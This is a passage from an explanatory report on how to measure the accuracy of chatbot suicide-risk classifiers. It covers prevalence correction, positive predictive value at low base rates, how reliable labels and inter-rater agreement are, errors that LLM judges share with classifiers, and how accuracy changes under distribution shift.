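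Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the share of people who test positive, called the apparent rate. Those people are either true cases that the test caught or non-cases that it wrongly flagged:

apparent rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Solving for p then gives

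p = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the apparent rate is 0.15% and specificity is 99.85%, the numerator is 0.0015 + 0.9985 − 1, which is zero. False alarms would then account for the whole 0.15%, even with no true cases. ChatGPT certainly has some suicidal users, so this is an extreme case, but small departures from perfect specificity change the estimate a lot.

| Specificity of the measuring system | True rate if sensitivity is 95% | True rate if sensitivity is 50% |
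|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.90% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| 99.99% | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| 100% | 0.16% | 0.30% |

With 800 million users, the positive estimates range from about 420,000 to 2.4 million people. OpenAI did not say whether 0.15% was the raw share its system detected or a figure corrected for errors. If it was the raw share, the system's specificity must have been at least about 99.85%, because a less specific system would have wrongly flagged more than 0.15% of users. That is far better than the 95% or 99% in the worked example, but the system that measured the rate may not be the one that runs during conversations.

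The correction is only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used in it. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the correction needs unbiased estimates of accuracy for the application in question, so estimates from posts on a suicide forum would not be suitable for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Sensitivity, specificity and the flag rate must also be measured over the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applied the correction to an LLM judge (a language model that labels text in place of a human rater) but acknowledged that the result was only a rough illustration, because it had measured sensitivity per failure pattern and the flag rate per conversation turn. An operator would make the same mistake if it used per-message sensitivity to correct the share of users flagged.

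Researchers usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled examples, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. When the condition is rare, a labelled set of ordinary size is much too small to estimate specificity precisely enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 labelled non-cases, and so had to set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one dataset from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms make up less than a tenth of an apparent rate of 0.15%, an operator would need about 20,000 confirmed non-cases with no false flags.

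Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing, which left no signal to correct. A flag rate near zero could mean that true cases are rare or that the classifier misses them.

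Reviewers can partly avoid this circularity by checking a random sample of the 0.15% of users who were flagged. If they judged 60% of the sample to be true cases, at least 0.09% of all users would be true cases, whatever the classifier's specificity. The figure is a minimum because it leaves out the true cases the classifier missed.

### Predicting a death is a different problem

OpenAI's 0.15% concerns signs present in a conversation now, and deaths are far rarer. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died at that rate, there would be about 80,000 suicides among them a year, or 1,500 a week. Even if all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million users who showed explicit signs that week, a classifier that identified this group perfectly would have a PPV of 0.13% for death within the week.

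The evidence on prediction comes mostly from health records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in *PLOS Medicine*, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases. It excluded studies that predicted only suicidal ideation or relied on self-reports. Thirty-six studies followed a cohort of patients through existing records, and 17 were case-control studies, which compare people who had the outcome with selected people who did not. Only three of the 53 were at low risk of bias.

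| Outcome and design | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either outcome, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The PPVs assume the cohort studies' one-year base rates of 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either outcome. The suicide rate is about 70 times the general population's, while the self-harm rate is only somewhat higher than the general population's 1.5%. In the cohort studies, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The specificities are near 95% partly because Spittal and colleagues used the threshold that flagged the riskiest 5% of people when a study gave several.

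Two studies from the same collection show how much the base rate matters. One used data on 600 children from emergency departments, nearly half of whom had self-harmed. The other used about 3.6 million records of mental health patients to predict suicide within 90 days. The likelihood ratios were almost the same, 10.4 and 11.0, but the positive predictive values (the share of flags that were correct) were 90.3% and 0.3%.

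Spittal and colleagues also calculated what an algorithm's PPV would be in different populations. The pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, so the column for a ratio of 10 shows slightly better performance than they found.

| Outcome and population | Base rate over a year | PPV, ratio of 10 | PPV, ratio of 20 | PPV, ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
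| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 43.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 90.5% |

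Even the bottom rows overstate the PPV for urgent decisions, because staff need to know who will harm themselves in the next few days or weeks, and fewer people do so in that time. For patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, the rate is 2.1% over four weeks, compared with the 6.5% used above, which cuts the PPV at a ratio of 20 from 58% to 30%. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets treatment.

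*The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) explains why better algorithms may not solve this. First, rarity makes a prediction model hard to build. Suppose an outcome affects 1% of people without a certain risk factor, and the factor doubles the risk. To have a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a study needs more than 5,000 people if half the population has the factor, and more than 14,000 if a tenth does. Models use many risk factors, and a common rule of thumb is that the data should include at least ten outcomes for each. The paper cites a machine-learning study that examined 2,978 risk factors with only 222 suicide-related outcomes, when the rule would have required almost 30,000.

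The second problem remains however large the study is. A model needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a 1% risk to 10%, 33 to raise it to 25%, and 99 to raise it to 50%. For a PPV of 50%, the people it flags must be at least 50 times as likely to have the outcome as those it doesn't flag, and 99 times as likely if its sensitivity is 50%. Epidemiologists rarely find effects that large. Corke and colleagues found a pooled odds ratio of 11.6 for machine-learning models of suicide, against 7.7 for all models, a difference that could be due to chance. A useful test's likelihood ratio is always smaller than its odds ratio, so these models fall well short of the likelihood ratio of 99 needed to raise a 1% risk to 50%.

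Fanshawe and Fazel think prediction may still help a clinician who also assesses the patient in other ways. Learning that a patient's risk is 5 to 10% instead of 1%, for instance, might prompt the clinician and patient to draw up a safety plan together. They also suggest that researchers could predict more common outcomes, such as self-harm or suicidal ideation, but doubt that clinicians would act differently in response.

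This argument applies much less to a classifier that detects ideation in the text, because it only has to recognize what a user has already written. A prediction model has to estimate something that hasn't happened yet and may depend on events nobody can foresee, such as a divorce next month. Very few people who aren't suicidal write that they have chosen a method and a date, so a message like that could plausibly have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or thousands. The ratio is much lower for a remark that everything feels pointless, which is common among people who aren't suicidal. A classifier could therefore have a high PPV for explicit statements and a low one for indirect remarks, and a single combined PPV would hide the difference.

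## The labels a classifier is scored against

Sensitivity and PPV depend on labels that a person or a model has assigned. If clinicians label a bleak joke as suicidal, a classifier that rightly ignores the joke appears to have missed a case. Operators can get labels from at least seven sources, and each records something different.

| Source of the label | What it records | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
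| Forum membership or keywords | Where people posted or which words they used | Counting a worried sister who posts on a suicide forum |
| Lay annotators | An untrained reader's impression of the text | Overrating dramatic wording |
| Clinicians reading a transcript | A trained reader's impression of the text | Missing a suicidal user who writes only about work |
| The user's questionnaire answers | What the person is willing to report | Missing a person who denies suicidal thoughts |
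| A clinical interview | A clinician's judgement after asking questions | Missing a person who conceals a plan |
| Later events in health records | Attempts and deaths that reached a hospital or register | Treating a suicidal person who survived the crisis as a non-case |
| An LLM judge | A model's reading of the text | Repeating the classifier's own mistakes |

A clinical interview comes closest to measuring the user's actual state, since the clinician can ask about whatever the text leaves out. But interviews are slow and expensive, and many users would decline them. Some researchers have gathered information from the people themselves on a larger scale. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues paired 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users with clinically valid psychosocial information about them. Most tests of text classifiers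 use cheaper labels that people assigned from the text alone.

Krishnan and colleagues point out that the labels in some datasets measure how harmful a post is, while those in others measure how much danger its author is in. A cheerful list of suicide methods may be very harmful to readers even though its author is in no danger, and the reverse may be true of a quiet goodbye note.

Datasets can also define the same label differently. Krishnan and colleagues sorted posts into Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt, and their Ideation level includes hopelessness and feeling like a burden. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) uses the same four names for 2,499 posts labelled by a computer science lecturer and four undergraduates, but requires an explicit suicidal expression for Ideation. A post that says only "I'm a burden to everyone" would be Ideation in the first dataset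 and Indicator in the second. A classifier that learned one scheme would lose points on the other simply because the definitions differ.

### Labels from forums and self-disclosure

Forum membership is the easiest label to collect, but it can be wrong. In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) asked four experts in suicide risk to read the posts of 245 people who had written on r/SuicideWatch. The experts judged 36 of them to be at no risk and another 50 to be at low risk. Labeling everyone on the forum as suicidal would have been wrong for about 15% of these people, or 35% if those at low risk are also counted as not suicidal.

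Labels also often come from people who announce a diagnosis online ("I have PTSD"). *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* explains why these labels can inflate accuracy. Such people probably post more about their disorder, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing the topic. They are also open about it, unlike the undiagnosed people a detector would be most useful for finding. When researchers took the labels from one forum and the text from the same users' posts elsewhere, accuracy was substantially lower.

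Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested such labels for schizophrenia, rather than suicidal ideation, on people whose diagnoses they knew. They trained three models on Twitter users whom earlier research methods would have labelled as having schizophrenia, and a fourth on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with it. They first cross-validated each model, repeatedly training it on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. Then they tested all four on 20 other patients and nine healthy people.

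| Label used for training | Cases and controls | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a schizophrenia support group | 861 and 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Stated the diagnosis on Twitter | 412 and 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Stated it, and psychiatrists believed them | 153 and 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 and 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model with the best score in cross-validation did worst on patients. An AUROC below 0.5 means a model tends to rank patients below healthy people. This one identified two of the 20 patients and wrongly flagged five of the nine controls. The group's followers included clinicians, charities and relatives, so the model had learned how people interested in mental health write. Words such as "stigma" and "mental health" raised its score, and swearing lowered it. It missed one patient who swore a lot and flagged a healthy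 person who had joked about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill".

The labels may not explain the whole drop. With 20 patients and nine controls, an AUROC of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.7. The proxy labels came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook, and only the fourth model had trained on Facebook text. Ernala and colleagues argue that language on the two sites was equivalent because a measure of word similarity gave 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls. But a related measure gave 0.91 for the support group's followers and the patients, and they treated that as a sign of how different those groups were. So the similarity scores can't rule out an effect of the platform.

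*Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a systematic review, found a similar pattern. Most of the studies it covers had no clinical diagnoses, and the two that did reported the most conservative results.

### Measuring how far raters agree

When people label the items, researchers usually check the labels by having two or more people label the same ones. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two readers label the same way, but it is misleading when true cases are rare. Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 conversations and each flag 10, with three in common. Their raw agreement is 98.6%, even though they both flagged only three of the 17 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

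| | Clinician B flags | Clinician B doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A flags** | 3 | 7 |
| **Clinician A doesn't flag** | 7 | 983 |

Two annotators label the same 1,000 conversations, and each flags 10 as showing a suicidal user. They agree on 986 conversations, or 98.6%, but when one flags a conversation, the other agrees only three times in ten. Nearly all of their agreement comes from the 983 conversations that neither flagged. Two people who each flagged 10 conversations at random would still be expected to agree on about 98% of the 1,000.

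Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

If two raters each flag 1% of conversations independently, the probability that both flag a given conversation is 0.01 × 0.01, and the probability that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99. The agreement expected by chance, pe, is the sum of these, 0.9802. If the raters actually agree on 98.6% of conversations, kappa is (0.986 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a related statistic for more than two raters. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

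Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat near misses as smaller disagreements. For the two clinicians, alpha is also 0.29. By a common convention, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions, and 0.80 or more is good.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It therefore depends on how much the items differ. If the variance between items is 1 and the combined variance from raters and error is also 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the same raters disagree just as much over items that are more alike, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.2.

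Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1 for unbalanced labels because kappa can be very low even when raters hardly ever disagree. In *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of Reddit posts for testing crisis detection, two clinicians labelled 60 posts. For past passive suicidal ideation, their kappa was −0.02 and their AC1 was 0.97. Those values result if each clinician used the label once, on different posts. The AC1 is high because they agreed that the label didn't apply to the other 58 posts, although they never applied it to the same post. For the clinicians with 1,000 conversations, AC1 would be 0.99, and it would still be 0.98 if they had never flagged the same conversation.

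A researcher can choose an agreement statistic that makes the labels look good. In *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), two people labelled 100 Reddit posts about using AI for mental health on 13 dimensions. Raw agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.95, kappa from 0.37 to 0.60, and AC1 from 0.64 to 0.94. The paper calls this "substantial to near-perfect agreement", which fits the AC1 figures but not the kappas. For a rare condition, printing the two-by-two table would be more informative, because it shows how often both raters identified a case.

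### Why clinicians agree in one study and not in another

Three recent sources differ widely on how well clinicians agree about chatbots and mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found agreement so poor that they question whether expert ratings can serve as a standard. The validation study of VERA-MH, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found that clinicians agreed well with each other and that an LLM judge agreed with them. OpenAI reported a level of agreement between those two.

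| Study | Raters | What they rated | Form of the rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 single replies from four models | Eight five-point scales | ICC of 0.09 to 0.30 |
| VERA-MH | 6 clinicians, three per conversation | 90 simulated conversations | Four categories on each of five dimensions | Alpha of 0.77 |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Replies in difficult conversations | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% raw agreement |

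OpenAI's agreement figures of 71–77% can't be compared with the others until they are corrected for chance, and the company didn't publish the data needed to do that. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable. In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, although they had four categories instead of two.

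The rating forms probably explain much of the gap between the other two studies. The choice of statistic doesn't explain it, because Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha and got 0.15 overall. The VERA-MH clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had provided a crisis resource. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions for each point on their scales, but had to judge matters of degree, such as how empathetic a reply was. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports the same contrast within one set of ratings. Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 for whether a chatbot had told the user to contact a specific resource, but 0.64 for whether it had directly recognized the risk.

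The raters' preparation also differed. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that maintains the test. They trained together and got feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues gave their three psychiatrists a single 90-minute session, and had chosen them for their different specialties and theoretical outlooks. Colleagues who train together may agree on company conventions that outsiders would reject. Disagreement among three psychiatrists chosen to differ can't show how much clinicians disagree in general.

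The replies may have lowered the ICC by giving the raters very little variation to agree about. One psychiatrist's scores averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on both scales for potential harm. The VERA-MH ratings, by contrast, were spread over all four categories, with about a quarter in the worst one.

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement was a matter of principle. One wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on the scale for boundaries and disclaimers. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. Jafari and colleagues conclude that further discussion wouldn't settle such differences and that averaging the scores produces a standard nobody holds. That seems right for this scale, though an operator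 could decide whether it wants a disclaimer and ask raters to check for one.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, raters disagreed more on high-stakes topics, but not a great deal more. The average deviation between raters was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal ideation and 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest figure. Jafari and colleagues also write that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but their figures don't clearly show this.

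The VERA-MH figures have weaknesses too. The most common disagreement between clinicians was the most extreme one, in which one chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". The LLM judge's alpha of 0.81 looks better than the clinicians' 0.77 only because it measures the judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict, which is steadier than any one clinician's ratings. When the researchers added the judge to the panel as one more rater, alpha was 0.76. Across the four judges they tried, sensitivity for replies that the majority considered potentially harmful ranged from 77% to 85%.

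All of these clinicians rated the chatbot's replies. A psychiatrist may be certain that a user is suicidal and still be unsure whether the reply was good, so neither the low figures nor the high ones show how well clinicians recognize risk.

### Clinicians judging a user's risk from text

Several studies have asked clinicians to judge the person who wrote the text, and agreement was mostly good. The four experts in Shing and colleagues' study sorted SuicideWatch users into no, low, moderate or severe risk, with an average alpha of 0.81. Alpha was 0.84 for the two experts given long instructions that listed risk factors such as access to firearms, and 0.77 for the two given only short definitions. The longer instructions probably helped, although comparing one pair with another is weak evidence. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using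 C-SSRS* (2021), four psychiatrists labelled 500 Reddit users with a pairwise agreement of 0.79 and a groupwise agreement of 0.69.

Krishnan and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96, but for only 20 of their 516 posts. The other 496 labels depend on one psychiatrist's judgement alone. Two other psychiatrists relabelled the 20 posts without a practice session, and each pair of raters differed on two or three, never by more than one level. A random sample of 20 would contain about two posts at the Ideation level, so the check provides almost no information about the boundary between Ideation and Behavior, the hardest for every automated method.

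Lay annotators are less reliable than experts. Shing and colleagues gave the long instructions to crowdworkers who had passed a short test, and the crowdworkers agreed with an alpha of 0.55. When they erred, they mostly rated the risk too high. If moderate and severe risk count as positive, their consensus had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 63% against the experts' labels. The specificity would be much better on ordinary conversations, because most of them don't come from people writing on a suicide forum.

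A kind of spectrum bias probably inflates the clinicians' agreement, since SuicideWatch posts range from a relative asking for advice to a person describing an attempt. Chatbot logs are harder to label consistently. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) labelled messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After three rounds of revising their definitions, the researchers' agreement averaged a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 across 28 kinds of behavior by users and chatbots.

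Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they all read the same words. If a suicidal user writes only about a tax return, every clinician will agree that there is no sign of risk. In the VERA-MH study, researchers assigned each simulated user a level of suicide risk, which allowed a rare comparison between clinicians' ratings and something outside the text. The ratings matched the assigned level 71.6% of the time, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were too low. Either the clinicians underestimated the risk, or the LLM that played the user didn't express it. Similar doubts would arise with a real user who says less than they feel.

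### How wrong labels distort the results

A few wrong labels can greatly lower the measured performance of a good classifier. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 100 true cases, and the reference standard labels all 100 correctly but has a specificity of 99%, so it also wrongly labels 99 of the other 9,900 conversations as cases. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 true cases. Researchers would then count the 99 false labels as misses and report a sensitivity of 100 / 199, or about 50%.

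Missing labels can make a classifier look less precise than it is. If the reference standard identifies only 70 of 100 real cases and adds no false ones, a perfect classifier will flag all 100, and 30 of its correct flags will be counted as false alarms.

| Reference standard | Conversations labelled as cases | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect classifier | Apparent PPV of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
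| Perfect | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 100% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 199 | 50% | 100% |
| 70% sensitivity, 100% specificity | 70 | 100% | 70% |
| 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 169 | 41% | 70% |

A perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity equals the reference standard's PPV, and its apparent PPV equals the reference standard's sensitivity. Labels therefore have the same base-rate problem as flags. If only 15 of the 10,000 conversations were true cases, raters with 99% specificity would make a perfect classifier appear to have 13% sensitivity. With 2,000 true cases, its apparent sensitivity would be 96%. A test set with many true cases has other faults, but it protects the sensitivity estimate from label errors.

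The instructions given to raters affect whether they more often overstate risk or miss it. Shing and colleagues told raters never to lower a rating because of a later, calmer post, which favors overstating risk. Byun and colleagues told clinicians not to assign a label without clear indicators, which favors missing it. In one of their examples, a person who had switched antidepressants several times mentioned having been "afraid of harming myself". The clinicians labelled the post as no crisis because the remark was brief and the rest concerned anxiety about pills. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both labelled it as past self-harm, which counted as an error, though under a more cautious rule the clinicians' label could reasonably have counted as the error instead.

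More raters help if their errors are independent, but a vote can't correct a mistake that all of them make. If three raters with independent errors each have a specificity of 99%, and two of them must agree before a conversation counts as a case, the 99 false labels fall to about three and the perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity rises to 97%.

### Errors that a classifier and an LLM judge share

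An LLM judge can label thousands of conversations overnight, and it is very consistent. In the VERA-MH study, five runs of the same judge on the same conversations agreed with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a judge can miss the same sort of case every time.

Suppose that 70 of 100 suicidal users say so explicitly and 30 only hint at it. A classifier that flags only the 70 explicit users has a sensitivity of 70%. If the judge that supplies the labels misses 30 users at random, it will label about 49 explicit users and 21 who hint as suicidal. The classifier flags 49 of those 70, so its measured sensitivity is 70%, which is correct. If the judge instead misses the 30 users who hint, it and the classifier identify the same 70 users, so the classifier's measured sensitivity is 100% even though both miss the other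 30.

Shared errors are likely when the two models learned from similar text, and more so when an LLM labelled the classifier's training data. Byun and colleagues used a majority vote of three LLMs to label about 4,000 training posts, but tested the resulting classifiers on clinicians' labels. They print four posts that GPT-5 and Claude got wrong, and the two models gave the same wrong answer on three. The researchers chose these posts, so the posts show that shared errors happen but not how often. In the VERA-MH study, two judges from different companies, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an alpha of 0.87 with each other, and 0.81 and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority. Either shared errors or chance could explain the difference, and no other pair of judges agreed that closely.

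The usual way of checking labels is to review those that models disagree with, which misses errors the models share. Byun and colleagues had a psychologist review 131 of their 600 test labels, chosen because they differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude. The review skipped any post on which a clinician and both models had made the same mistake. This kind of review also tends to raise the scores of the models used to choose the labels, since it can correct only labels they disagreed with.

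Moore and colleagues set a high threshold for their judge, a Gemini model, to label a message as expressing suicidal thoughts. They wanted to avoid false alarms, although they expected to miss more cases as a result. They report 69 validated messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, but they compared the judge with only 560 of their own labels, too few to show how many such messages it missed. The high threshold was reasonable for describing what happened in the logs, but an operator using the same judge as a reference standard would need to know what it missed.

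The VERA-MH paper advises against having a model judge itself or another model from the same family, and suggests pooling several judges. These steps should remove some shared errors, but judges that all read the same transcript will still miss a suicidal user who never mentions suicide.

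## Why accuracy changes when the text changes

Even with perfect labels, a classifier's accuracy in use may differ from its accuracy in a test. The test measures how often the classifier is right about one collection of text, and the messages users send next month may be different. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

A classifier's accuracy can change when users write differently from the people whose text it was trained on. For example, a classifier might be trained on long forum posts whose writers said plainly that they had been suicidal for years. A chatbot user in the same state might type "idk what the point is anymore lol". The danger is the same, but the training data had few examples like this, so the classifier may give the message a low score. Researchers call this difference in language covariate shift, and it can change both sensitivity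 and specificity.

*The base rate changes.* After a famous singer dies by suicide, the share of users who are true cases might double from 0.15% to 0.3%, even if people in each group write as they did before. If sensitivity stays at 95% and specificity at 99%, the PPV would rise from 12.5% to 22%. Calibration would also change. A conversation that scored 0.3 used to have a 30% chance of being a true case, but would have a 46% chance once the odds double.

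*The same words come to mean something else.* This is called concept shift, and it can be hard to notice because the text may look the same as before. Suppose an operator adds a story mode in which players type "end it now" to leave the story. The classifier gives the phrase the same score as before, but most people who type it are now players. It is more dangerous when a harmless phrase takes on a risky meaning, for instance if members of an online group adopt it as a code for suicide.

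If only the base rate changed, an operator could calculate the new PPV from its formula. The other two kinds of shift have no such formula, and moving a classifier to a new service usually involves all three, so the operator has to test the classifier again on the new text.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

A well-documented example from medicine is Epic Systems' model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations in Michigan measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

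The drop came partly from the new hospital and partly from differences in how the two evaluations were done. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded any score that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

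A later study kept the definition the same and changed only the hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that it had ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 in earlier external tests. The updated version did better in all four systems, but its results still varied, even though each system had first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own records.

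| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases, or raise far more false alarms, than it expected. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate but a higher PPV than Michigan, because the model gave fewer false alarms there. Wong and colleagues think the model detects infections that patients have on arrival better than those that develop during a complicated stay, which are more common at large specialist hospitals.

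Differences in hospital routine also mattered. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed cases, sensitivity at the same thresholds falls from 60% to 54% at Emory and to 42% at Michigan.

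Wong and colleagues' results for the updated version were close to the range Epic reported, 0.83 to 0.86, so a vendor's figure isn't always inflated. They still advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. A chatbot operator that licenses a classifier and keeps the default threshold has the same reason to test it on its own users.

### From posts and clinical notes to chat

Researchers noticed the problem in mental-health classifiers before chatbots were common. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression on one social media platform and tested them on others. Accuracy fell substantially, and they found confounding factors that could make a classifier look better than it was. Those classifiers were much simpler than current LLMs, and their labels were proxies rather than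 diagnoses.

*Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a 2026 systematic review, found that research on suicide detection relies heavily on English text from Reddit, X and similar platforms. Forum users write for strangers and often explain their whole situation in one long post, whereas a chatbot user can reveal the same things in fragments between unrelated requests, such as help with a cover letter.

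Newer models usually handle unfamiliar text better, but a good average can hide a poor result on suicide. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* used LLMs to find symptoms in clinical notes. Overall accuracy carried over well from one group of patients to another, but sensitivity for suicidal ideation fell. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a sensitivity of 1.00 on notes about patients with an implanted nerve stimulator and 0.80 on a second collection of notes. Every other model in the study also did worse on the second collection.

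Suicide risk is even harder to detect in text where people describe themselves more generally. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, the best LLM had an AUROC of only 0.73 for suicide risk when it read patients' narratives about how they saw themselves. Results for depression were better. This suggests how much accuracy a classifier could lose when the text isn't about suicide, although the study didn't test moving a model from one kind of text to another.

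### Indirect and coded language

Moving from explicit to indirect statements affects models differently. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) compared results on explicit Reddit posts with results on DeepSuiMind, a set of test cases in which the suicidal thoughts are only implied. The F1 score of BERT, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-4o-mini, fell from 97.4% on Reddit to 93.9% on DeepSuiMind. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 91–93% on Reddit to more than 96% on DeepSuiMind with its best prompts.

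That is surprising, because *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSuiMind, found that eight widely used LLMs struggled with its 1,308 cases. The cases were based on psychological theories of negative thinking and on real situations. The prompts may explain the difference. One of the successful prompts was called "bearish", and if it instructed the model to expect the worst, the model would have caught more hidden cases but also raised more false alarms on Reddit.

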